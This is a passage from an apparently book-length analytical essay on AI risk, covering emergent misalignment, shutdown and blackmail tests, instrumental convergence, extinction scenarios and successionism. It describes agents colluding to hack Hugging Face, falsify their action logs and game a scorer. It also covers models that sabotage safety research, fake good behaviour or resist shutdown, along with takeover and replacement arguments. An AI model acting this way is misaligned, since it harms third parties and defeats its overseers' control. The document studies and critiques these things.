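Thorstad concludes that this is far from showing that an AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The task was harmless, there was only one study, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model, Grok 4. These are fair objections, but a developer can release a model like that to millions of people, so it is not very reassuring that the other twelve resisted less.

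### Broad hostility from narrow training

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

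When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the hostility largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. Since the code was nearly identical, the difference must have come from the kind of assistant the examples implied. This is consistent with imitation, because a malicious programmer is a familiar character who would probably give malicious advice about other things too.

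Researchers have since looked for this character inside models. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers in other subjects, and after reinforcement learning. It also identified a pattern of internal activity, which it called a "toxic persona", that researchers could adjust to make a model more or less hostile. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless material reversed the hostility, even when the material was unrelated to good behaviour.

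The 2026 work on persona subspaces shows that such patterns exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning raised its rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these patterns by searching a million web documents for text that activated them in four models that anyone can download. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models hostile, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. A model may therefore learn from stories how villains behave, but start behaving like one only when its training examples show the assistant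 acting that way.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the hostility varies a good deal between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. A machine with a settled aim of harming people would probably be more consistent. Writing that AI should enslave humans is also much easier than planning it and carrying it out.

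### Training on text about hostile AI

If models imitate characters, then articles and stories about dangerous AI could help to produce it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added AI-written documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well, amounting to about 1 per cent of the training text. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Before any training as assistants, the models chose the bad action this often:

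| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. Extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in scenarios the stories covered, while examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect. Random guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so even the 51 per cent figure does not indicate a general preference for harm.

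The researchers then trained all the models as assistants in the same way. Afterwards, the model pretrained with the extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early. But when they added the bad examples late in pretraining, some of the harm remained after the assistant training.

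These models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far fewer than the leading models, and they only answered multiple-choice questions. Good examples also failed to protect them against emergent misalignment. The results support including good examples in training, but not stopping people from writing about the dangers of AI.

### Whether models favour their own kind

Loyalty to a group can make people cruel to outsiders, so it matters whether AI systems side with one another. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description. If companies let AI agents do their buying or hiring, people who write their own advertisements or applications could lose out.

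This preference seems to reflect a shared taste for the way models write, and need not be loyalty. A model that favoured its own side might be expected to favour its own writing most, and to favour it more than other models did. A reanalysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable effect of this kind. People could still lose work because of this preference.

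*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested for loyalty more directly, using a method that psychologists developed for people in the 1970s. Experimenters sort people into two groups on trivial grounds, such as which painter they prefer, and ask them to divide rewards between members of the groups. People tend to favour their own group. AI agents did the same when every participant was artificial, but the bias disappeared when they learned that the other group was entirely human. It could return when they were unsure whether the others were human.

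Imitation could explain both halves of this result. Human writing is full of favouritism toward one's own group, and training as an assistant then teaches a model to treat people well. If so, the good treatment is less reliable when a model can't tell who it is dealing with, as is common online.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to hack a practice target using one particular flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an experimental OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

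METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. It sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, often finding several for one agent. 97 agents wanted access to, or information about, the program that scored the test, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted passwords or computing resources that they could share. METR's categories included neither hostility to people nor a wish to survive.

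The scorer interested them because they wrongly thought it would check how they had produced their answers. They had already found a way to get the right answers without solving the tasks, and could have passed by handing those in. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, rather than protecting their continued operation at all costs. Other agents asked one that had a very large budget of computing time left to end its run early as an experiment. It decided that its own prospects were already near zero and called the sacrifice "rational". Another wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead because the information would help many others.

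METR found that 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping peers or the group. This resembles human loyalty, but an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. METR did not investigate how much that training affected their behavior. Shared discoveries could also help an agent with its own task.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as manipulation. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One summed up its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

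METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records because they were far too long for people to read. METR warns that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so the account may be too charitable. The counts of motives are also rough because the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

### Whether the tests are too contrived

The blackmail test puts a shutdown deadline and an affair in the same inbox, so critics say it prompts the model to continue the story in the obvious way. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly supports this criticism. But a model that played a villain while controlling a real email account would send a real threat, and knowing that it was role-playing would be little help to the victim.

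Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed only because it took the scenario for a test. A good score on a safety test may also partly reflect a model's ability to spot tests.

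A good score on one test can also mislead about how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the same tests without that training, but Kutasov and colleagues say that even this result does not guarantee it is safe in other situations.

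The incidents of 2026 partly answer the critics, since the attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company and nobody had written a scenario that led to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

The setting was still unusual, because OpenAI had given a very persistent model hacking tasks that were often impossible. An agent booking flights would have less reason to attack anyone. The attack shows that agents can do serious harm to people without being hostile to them, but it doesn't confirm the most dramatic result of the fictional tests, that models will threaten people to avoid being switched off.

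Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on a repost suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Both could be right, since trying so hard made the agents dangerous.

### Which explanation fits which result

Imitation explains emergent misalignment best. A model that had learned only to produce insecure code would not start praising slavery, and its behavior would not depend on what the code was for. Imitation also explains why Claude behaved worse under another name, since a name should not matter to a model that was only calculating how to reach its goal.

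Pursuit of task success fits the shutdown tests better than imitation of rebellious computers in fiction. The models resisted when stopping seemed to conflict with the assignment and complied when it was clearly part of the assignment, even when told they would be wiped. If they had been imitating those characters, being told this should have made them resist.

The attack on Hugging Face needs more than one explanation. The agents' wish to pass an impossible test is consistent with a motive to succeed at tasks, and it led them to reason that a company's private data might contain information about the scorer. But an agent that only wanted to pass its own test would not give up its chance for the sake of others. Either its goal had widened to include the group's success, or it was following its training to collaborate, or it had picked up something like human loyalty from text.

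One kind of motive can also lead to another. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security course, the wider misbehaviour depended more on what the cheating implied about the assistant than on the cheating itself. Rewarding task success can therefore worsen a model's character if it learns to succeed by breaking the rules.

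Researchers could try to find out what drove the Hugging Face agents by training versions of the model with and without the collaborative tasks and giving them the same test. METR has called for investigations into how training produces such motives, but its inquiry did not cover this question. METR also could not run new tests on the experimental model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

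## From a hostile or indifferent superintelligence to human extinction

The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company without showing any hostility to people. To wipe out humanity, a superintelligence would need a motive for doing something that kills people, the ability to overcome their resistance, and an opportunity to act before they stopped it. It would also have to continue until nobody was left, because taking control would not by itself cause extinction.

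### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that an AI system with a harmless goal may still cause harm. He expects advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage and acquire resources, unless their builders counteract these tendencies.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It can't count if somebody switches it off, and it would count less if somebody changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire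 more computers, because they would help it count faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

The sand-counter doesn't need to fear death or dislike anyone. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

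A modest goal isn't automatically safe either. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain of success each time. If acquiring more resources had no downside for it, it would keep acquiring them to run more checks. This applies only to a machine that tries to make success as likely as possible, since one that required only 99 per cent certainty would stop when it reached that level.

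Bostrom says the instrumental convergence thesis is less clear when an agent faces others of similar power. Rivals may already hold the resources it wants, and he admits that nobody fully understands the strategies that would result. In Quillette, Boudry objects more broadly that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He finds natural selection a more convincing source of selfish machines because it has demonstrably produced selfish animals.

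### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, state part of the thesis mathematically. They model the world as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They ask what is optimal for most reward functions.

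Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best outcome. With three rooms, each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. If the rewards are random and independent, shutdown is best one time in four. With 999 rooms, it would be best one time in a thousand.

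Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average across a range of goals. If the reward for each ending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent can expect 1/2 with only one possible ending, 2/3 with a choice of two, and 3/4 with a choice of three. Moving to where it can choose among more endings therefore increases the agent's power. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost ends the game, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the usual score.

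An agent can therefore be reluctant to shut down because of the choices available to it, without any instinct for survival. But these theorems describe perfect decisions in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely perfect. Later theorems cover some imperfect policies and some agents with learned goals, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower others.

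Counting possible goals is also a poor way to predict what developers will build, because developers don't choose goals at random. A company that trains a model to accept shutdown is aiming for one of the rare goals that favour going left. Its success depends on training, which the theorems don't cover.

### Whether power is worth the trouble

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it developed advanced technology first.

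Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are random and works out which choices they would favour. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, one toward preserving its present desires, and one toward choices that allow more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that these results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

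One reply is that gaining power would take a superintelligence much less effort than it takes us. Gallow answers that effort deters an agent only if the agent wants to avoid it, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because the risk of failure also deters people from seeking power, and a more capable machine would face less of that risk whatever it wanted. The milk-fetching machine might well take over the city's traffic lights if it could do so in a millisecond.

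In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He proves that we can't always rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, we can't guess whether a stranger would choose a ticket good for Paris or Rome over one good for Lima or Quito. But a ticket good for any city in the world is at least as useful as either of these to every traveller. Tarsney therefore finds that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence without rivals might be such an agent.

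Other philosophers are more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which none of its leading defences establishes. Many goals may give a machine some reason to want a little more power, but that is far from a reason to leave humanity with none. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case also depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and finds that existing accounts of this do not support the dangerous conclusion. Gallow accepts goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep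 its goals.

These objections show that rationality alone does not imply catastrophe, but a particular machine could still be dangerous. The Hugging Face agents went after passwords and computing resources that nobody had told them to take, so trained systems sometimes seek power as a means to other ends.

A machine that wanted power might still leave people alive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such a machine to a nation state. States seek power without destroying every competitor, and they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

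### Extinction as a side effect

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A model that behaves well in training may have preferences that match the intended ones only in training. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugary food supplied energy. People now make sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence could likewise satisfy its own strange preferences in ways its developers never imagined, and Yudkowsky and Soares think these would almost certainly not involve flourishing people.

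People would then be in the way. The machine might want the land they live on or the materials in their bodies. As Yudkowsky puts it in a line Gallow quotes, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It might also kill people deliberately, without needing to hate them, to stop them from building a second superintelligence that would compete with it.

Growth in machines' energy use could kill everyone through waste heat, even if the machines never meant to harm anyone. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight. Suppose machines started from today's human level and doubled their energy use every year, using fusion or some other fuel. In less than 13 years, they would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. By a simple calculation, the Earth would have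 to be roughly 50°C hotter to radiate the extra heat away. Even survivors in bunkers or polar camps would die.

This scenario explains better than a war does why no one would survive, but people would notice the factories long before the heat became lethal, so the machines would first have to defeat them. The argument about preferences is also less certain than its proponents suggest. Developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution involved no such checks. Human desires have drifted from what evolution favoured, but most people still love their children. A machine whose preferences imperfectly match ours could therefore still have some concern for people, and models that learn from human writing are more likely to have it than the sand-counter is.

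### Fear, rivalry and revenge

A human-like superintelligence could have familiar reasons to attack besides the fear of deletion. It might resent having worked for people without pay, or it might want to rule. If it was an emulation, it might remember that its owners had deleted thousands of its copies.

People with these motives usually have reason to stop killing before everyone is dead. Fear subsides once an enemy can do no more harm, a tyrant still needs subjects, and people who want to win generally want someone to know that they have won. People mostly take revenge on those they blame, though they have often blamed an entire nation or religion. Even those who committed genocide wanted their own group to survive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, looked forward to an apocalypse but expected its own members to live through it. Unlike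 any human mass murderer, a machine that resembled us but did not count itself as human could hate all of humanity without hating its own group.

Several human motives would favour sparing us, including a copy's love for the original's family, a wish for human admiration, compassion for strangers, curiosity, and the attachment to the past that makes people restore ruins and record dying languages. People also spend a lot of money protecting animals that are of no practical use to them.

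But compassion is often weak toward those who seem distant or inferior, as the treatment of farm animals shows. A machine could also have a motive to keep people alive without having one to treat them well. If it enjoyed domination, it might keep its subjects in misery, which the sand-counter would have no reason to do.

It is therefore easier to imagine a human-like machine starting a war against humanity, but easier to imagine an indifferent one continuing until everyone is dead.

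### Whether a machine could kill everyone

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

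The researchers concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or by extreme, deliberate heating of the planet, though either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. Even if something killed 99.99 per cent of people, more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough to revive the species eventually.

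According to the study, to cause human extinction an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed, since it would still have survivors to find. A machine that depended on people for repairs would fail at this last stage, or would have good reason not to start.

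The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods RAND considered.

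The reply is right that humanity could lose control long before it faced extinction, and that killing everyone would then be much easier. But a completely defeated humanity would no longer threaten the machine, so the machine would have less reason to keep killing in self-defense. It could still have a motive to kill if it needed land or energy. The waste-heat scenario also conflicts with RAND's requirement that the AI adopt extinction as an objective, since machines that had already taken control could cause extinction while pursuing something else.

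A system's opportunities depend partly on what people notice. Developers might try to train away any attempt to gain power, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if power helps a system get results that its trainers reward, punishing the attempts they see may teach it to seek power where nobody is watching. Other AI systems could help people watch it, but they might instead join it, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

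### How weaker species and peoples have fared

Some people expect a superintelligence to treat us as our ancestors supposedly treated the Neanderthals. In 2014, the archaeologist Tom Higham and colleagues estimated from radiocarbon dates that the two groups overlapped in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years before the Neanderthals disappeared, about 40,000 years ago. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa inherit about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

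The cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance is uncertain. Modern humans may have taken the best hunting grounds, brought diseases or occasionally fought them. But Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and in 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues found in simulations that inbreeding and random swings in births and deaths could have been enough to make populations of that size die out. The case shows that one human species can outlast another without any known plan to exterminate it. But it is a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence would act, and today's population of eight billion is too large to die out by chance.

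Russell calls humanity's position the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas' survival now depends on our decisions. This fits Sutton's claim that power goes to the most intelligent. Hunting, disease and forest clearing have endangered gorillas, though hardly anybody wants them extinct. Yet the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 680 in 2008 to just over 1,000 in 2018, largely because rangers and vets protected them and tourists paid to see them. The minority of people who cared were enough to bring about this recovery, but they had the support of laws and money.

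Larger losses began before there were any conservationists. About 50,000 years ago there were 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed over a tonne, and only 11 survive. Researchers still argue about how much was due to hunting and how much to climate, but hunters could have caused extinctions without killing many animals. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths could grow by at most 3 per cent a year, and hunters killed 4 per cent. The population would shrink by 1 per cent a year, which is only a third over one person's forty years of hunting, and die out in a little over 900 years.

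Deliberate attempts at eradication have a much poorer record. Besides smallpox, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, the cattle plague rinderpest, in 2011. The campaign against polio began in 1988, and the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. People have cleared rats from many islands, but nobody expects to clear them from a continent.

Humans have caused far more extinctions by taking what they wanted than by trying to exterminate something they hated. Part of the reason is that the pests and viruses they tried to exterminate reproduce quickly and hide well, while mammoths reproduced slowly and were easy to find. Humans also reproduce slowly, but they live almost everywhere, as rats do, and can plan their own defence. A superintelligence might also be much better at eradication than humans are.

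Colonial conquest is a closer comparison in one respect, because the weaker side could plan and negotiate. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies who had their own grievances against the Aztecs. An AI could similarly recruit some people against others. The population of the Americas then fell by perhaps 90 per cent, mainly because of diseases that Europeans had mostly brought unintentionally, but tens of millions of indigenous people live there today.

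The outcome also depended on what the conquerors wanted. In Mexico, the Spanish wanted workers and taxpayers as well as land. In Tasmania, British settlers mainly wanted the land, and within about thirty years of their arrival in 1803, killings, disease and deportation had reduced an Aboriginal population of several thousand to a few hundred. Even there, descendants survive. If these cases are any guide, a superintelligence would be most dangerous to people if it wanted their resources and did not need their labour.

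### Whether trade would protect people

Economists have a standard argument that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or inspect 10 bridges, while a person can write one program or inspect one bridge. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 programs for each bridge it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person five programs in exchange for inspecting a bridge, both gain. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it holds however large the machine's lead becomes.

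But the argument from comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps its own property. Suppose the energy and materials that support the person for an hour could run a second machine for an hour. The first machine would get one bridge inspected by hiring the person, but ten by taking the person's resources and running the second machine. Horses had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work when tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960 because their owners had better uses for the money and the pasture.

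Unlike horses, people own property and can go to court. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that advanced machines would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws protected people, he argues, machines that broke them to rob us would put the whole system at risk. This is plausible while machines and people share markets and courts. But a legal system can protect the strong from one another without protecting the weak. In the nineteenth century, the United States enforced contracts between its citizens while repeatedly breaking its treaties with Native American nations.

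A deal might work better if people offered it before the machine was sure of winning. Suppose a machine believes it could seize everything with probability p, and would get nothing if it failed. People offer it a share s of the world's resources, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability q. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should accept when q × s is greater than p. If q is 80 per cent, any share over a quarter is enough when p is 20 per cent, but even all of the world's resources would be too little when p is 90 per cent.

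A machine with a modest goal is easier to satisfy. If it needs only 1 per cent of the world's resources, at the same level of trust it should accept an offer of that much unless its chance of seizing power is above 80 per cent. However, each side would have to trust the other. Bostrom suggests that agents could make keeping their commitments one of their final goals and let others verify the change. People cannot yet inspect a model well enough to verify this, and a machine would have no comparable way to inspect a government.

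### What sparing humanity would cost

Even if people had nothing to trade, a superintelligence might give up very little by leaving them alone. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use all the rest might spare people even if it cared about them only slightly.

Yudkowsky replied to this argument in a 2024 essay. He compared it to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77, which is roughly the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault could easily afford it, but he probably wouldn't give it to a stranger who asked, because he would have no reason to. This is a good answer if the machine has no concern for people. But many billionaires give away far more than one part in two billion of their wealth, so a superintelligence with even a weak version of ordinary human generosity would probably give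 up that small a share of its resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slight concern for humans would be of the right kind. A machine with a faint liking for human conversation might find that simulated conversations satisfied it better and used less energy. This worry is serious for a mind whose preferences came from imperfect training, but less so for a faithful copy of a human brain, which would care about particular people and would not accept a simulation of its daughter as a replacement for her.

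Protecting people would also be a much greater burden on the machine at the start. Until it could build in space, everything it had would be on Earth, and it might have to limit its mines, factories and waste heat to keep people safe. A patient machine without rivals would still lose little from the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies beyond our reach each year. But a machine racing another superintelligence could lose everything by waiting, so it might sacrifice people it would otherwise have preferred to keep.

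## Whether being natural or inevitable would make replacement good

Most people who argue about whether a superintelligence would spare humanity agree that our extinction would be terrible. A minority think that machines could become better than us in ways that matter morally, and that we should then let them replace us. Both critics and supporters call this view successionism.

Some successionists appeal to the necessity claim. They say that machines are the natural next step of evolution, so we should welcome them. This argument needs a premise that they rarely state:

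1. Evolution will replace people with more intelligent machines.
2. Whatever evolution brings about is good.
3. It will therefore be good when machines replace people.

The second premise is hard to accept once somebody states it. Evolution produced the smallpox virus, and people were right to eradicate it.

### From what is natural to what is good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts can still matter to a moral argument. If a bridge is about to collapse, that is a reason to keep people off it, but only because we also think their lives are worth protecting.

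The biologist T. H. Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender, yet he denied that people could learn how to live from evolution. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he pointed out that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as kind people do. He thought societies improve morally by resisting the struggle for existence, much as a gardener protects plants that would lose to weeds.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer for treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". We can agree that something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is better, which would be pointless if the two terms meant the same. Some philosophers reply that terms with different meanings can still refer to one thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But successionists would then have to show that being better and being more evolved are the same thing.

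A recent version of the argument appeals to physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. According to its principles, which Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. The movement aims to speed up this process. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't give anyone a reason to help, just as gravity doesn't give anyone a duty to jump.

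Inevitability has slightly more bearing on what we should do, because nobody can have a duty to prevent something unpreventable. But people can still regret an inevitable replacement, and they might be able to delay it or change how it happens, just as we go to the doctor even though everyone eventually dies. Sutton seems to accept this, since he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and treated how to feel about it as a further question.

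### Successors as offspring

Sutton encourages people to feel positive about succession. He describes four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He expects the designers of AI to understand how intelligence works and so be able to change it, whereas parents can have a child without that understanding. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

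He also thinks we can choose to see AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He warns against entitlement, the feeling that we were here first and should always have things our way. He says most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and he thinks humanity's record is poor enough that he is open to change. He would rather people work toward goals for their own lives and families than try to control the whole future.

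Moravec takes a similar view of his "mind children". In a passage Kulveit quotes, he says he is less alarmed than many because he considers future machines "ourselves in more potent form". De Garis has written that the prospect of building godlike machines fills him with religious awe, which drives him on despite possibly horrible consequences. That feeling explains his choice but gives people who do not share it no reason to make the same one. The enormous processing speed he expects of artilects is not a reason either, since speed does not measure how much a life is worth.

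People could have artificial offspring without being replaced by them, and some of the reasons for building such machines are not reasons to give up on people. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, hope that AI will carry life beyond Earth, or leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

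### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* offers a more careful argument that does not depend on evolution. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of ours, including consciousness, and that designers could fairly easily leave out ageing and human vices such as cruelty.

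He then considers what we owe to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain to ourselves. But a climate policy also affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people living in the hotter world might never have existed under a different policy, so they can't say that ours made them worse off. Shiller reasons that if ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because we would be choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. In that case, we should also choose a much better-off population when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

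Artificial creatures could be that population, since they might have far better lives than ours while using less land and energy. Shiller concludes that once we can build them, we should arrange our own extinction. He imagines each generation having fewer children until nobody is left, and he rules out force and suicide. He does not call this a duty, and he would not stop anyone from having children.

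One objection is that struggle and imperfection make human lives valuable. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever difficulties are good for them, and that it would be a strange coincidence if we already had the ideal amount of misery. Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks that it will probably be easier to start from scratch, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. He answers people who value diversity by saying that artificial creatures could vary more than we do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

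His ban on force makes extinction unlikely. Suppose 99 per cent of people had no children, but the other 1 per cent, about 80 million people, had three per couple. If their descendants did the same, the twelfth generation would number about ten billion. Children don't always share their parents' wishes, so the descendants might not all want large families, but the plan would still succeed only if nearly everyone kept agreeing to it for centuries.

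### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks a machine should replace us only if it is a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes part of his description of such a successor, which would surpass humanity in capability and intelligence, among other things. In his own essays, he emphasises that it must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, an ability he calls autopoiesis.

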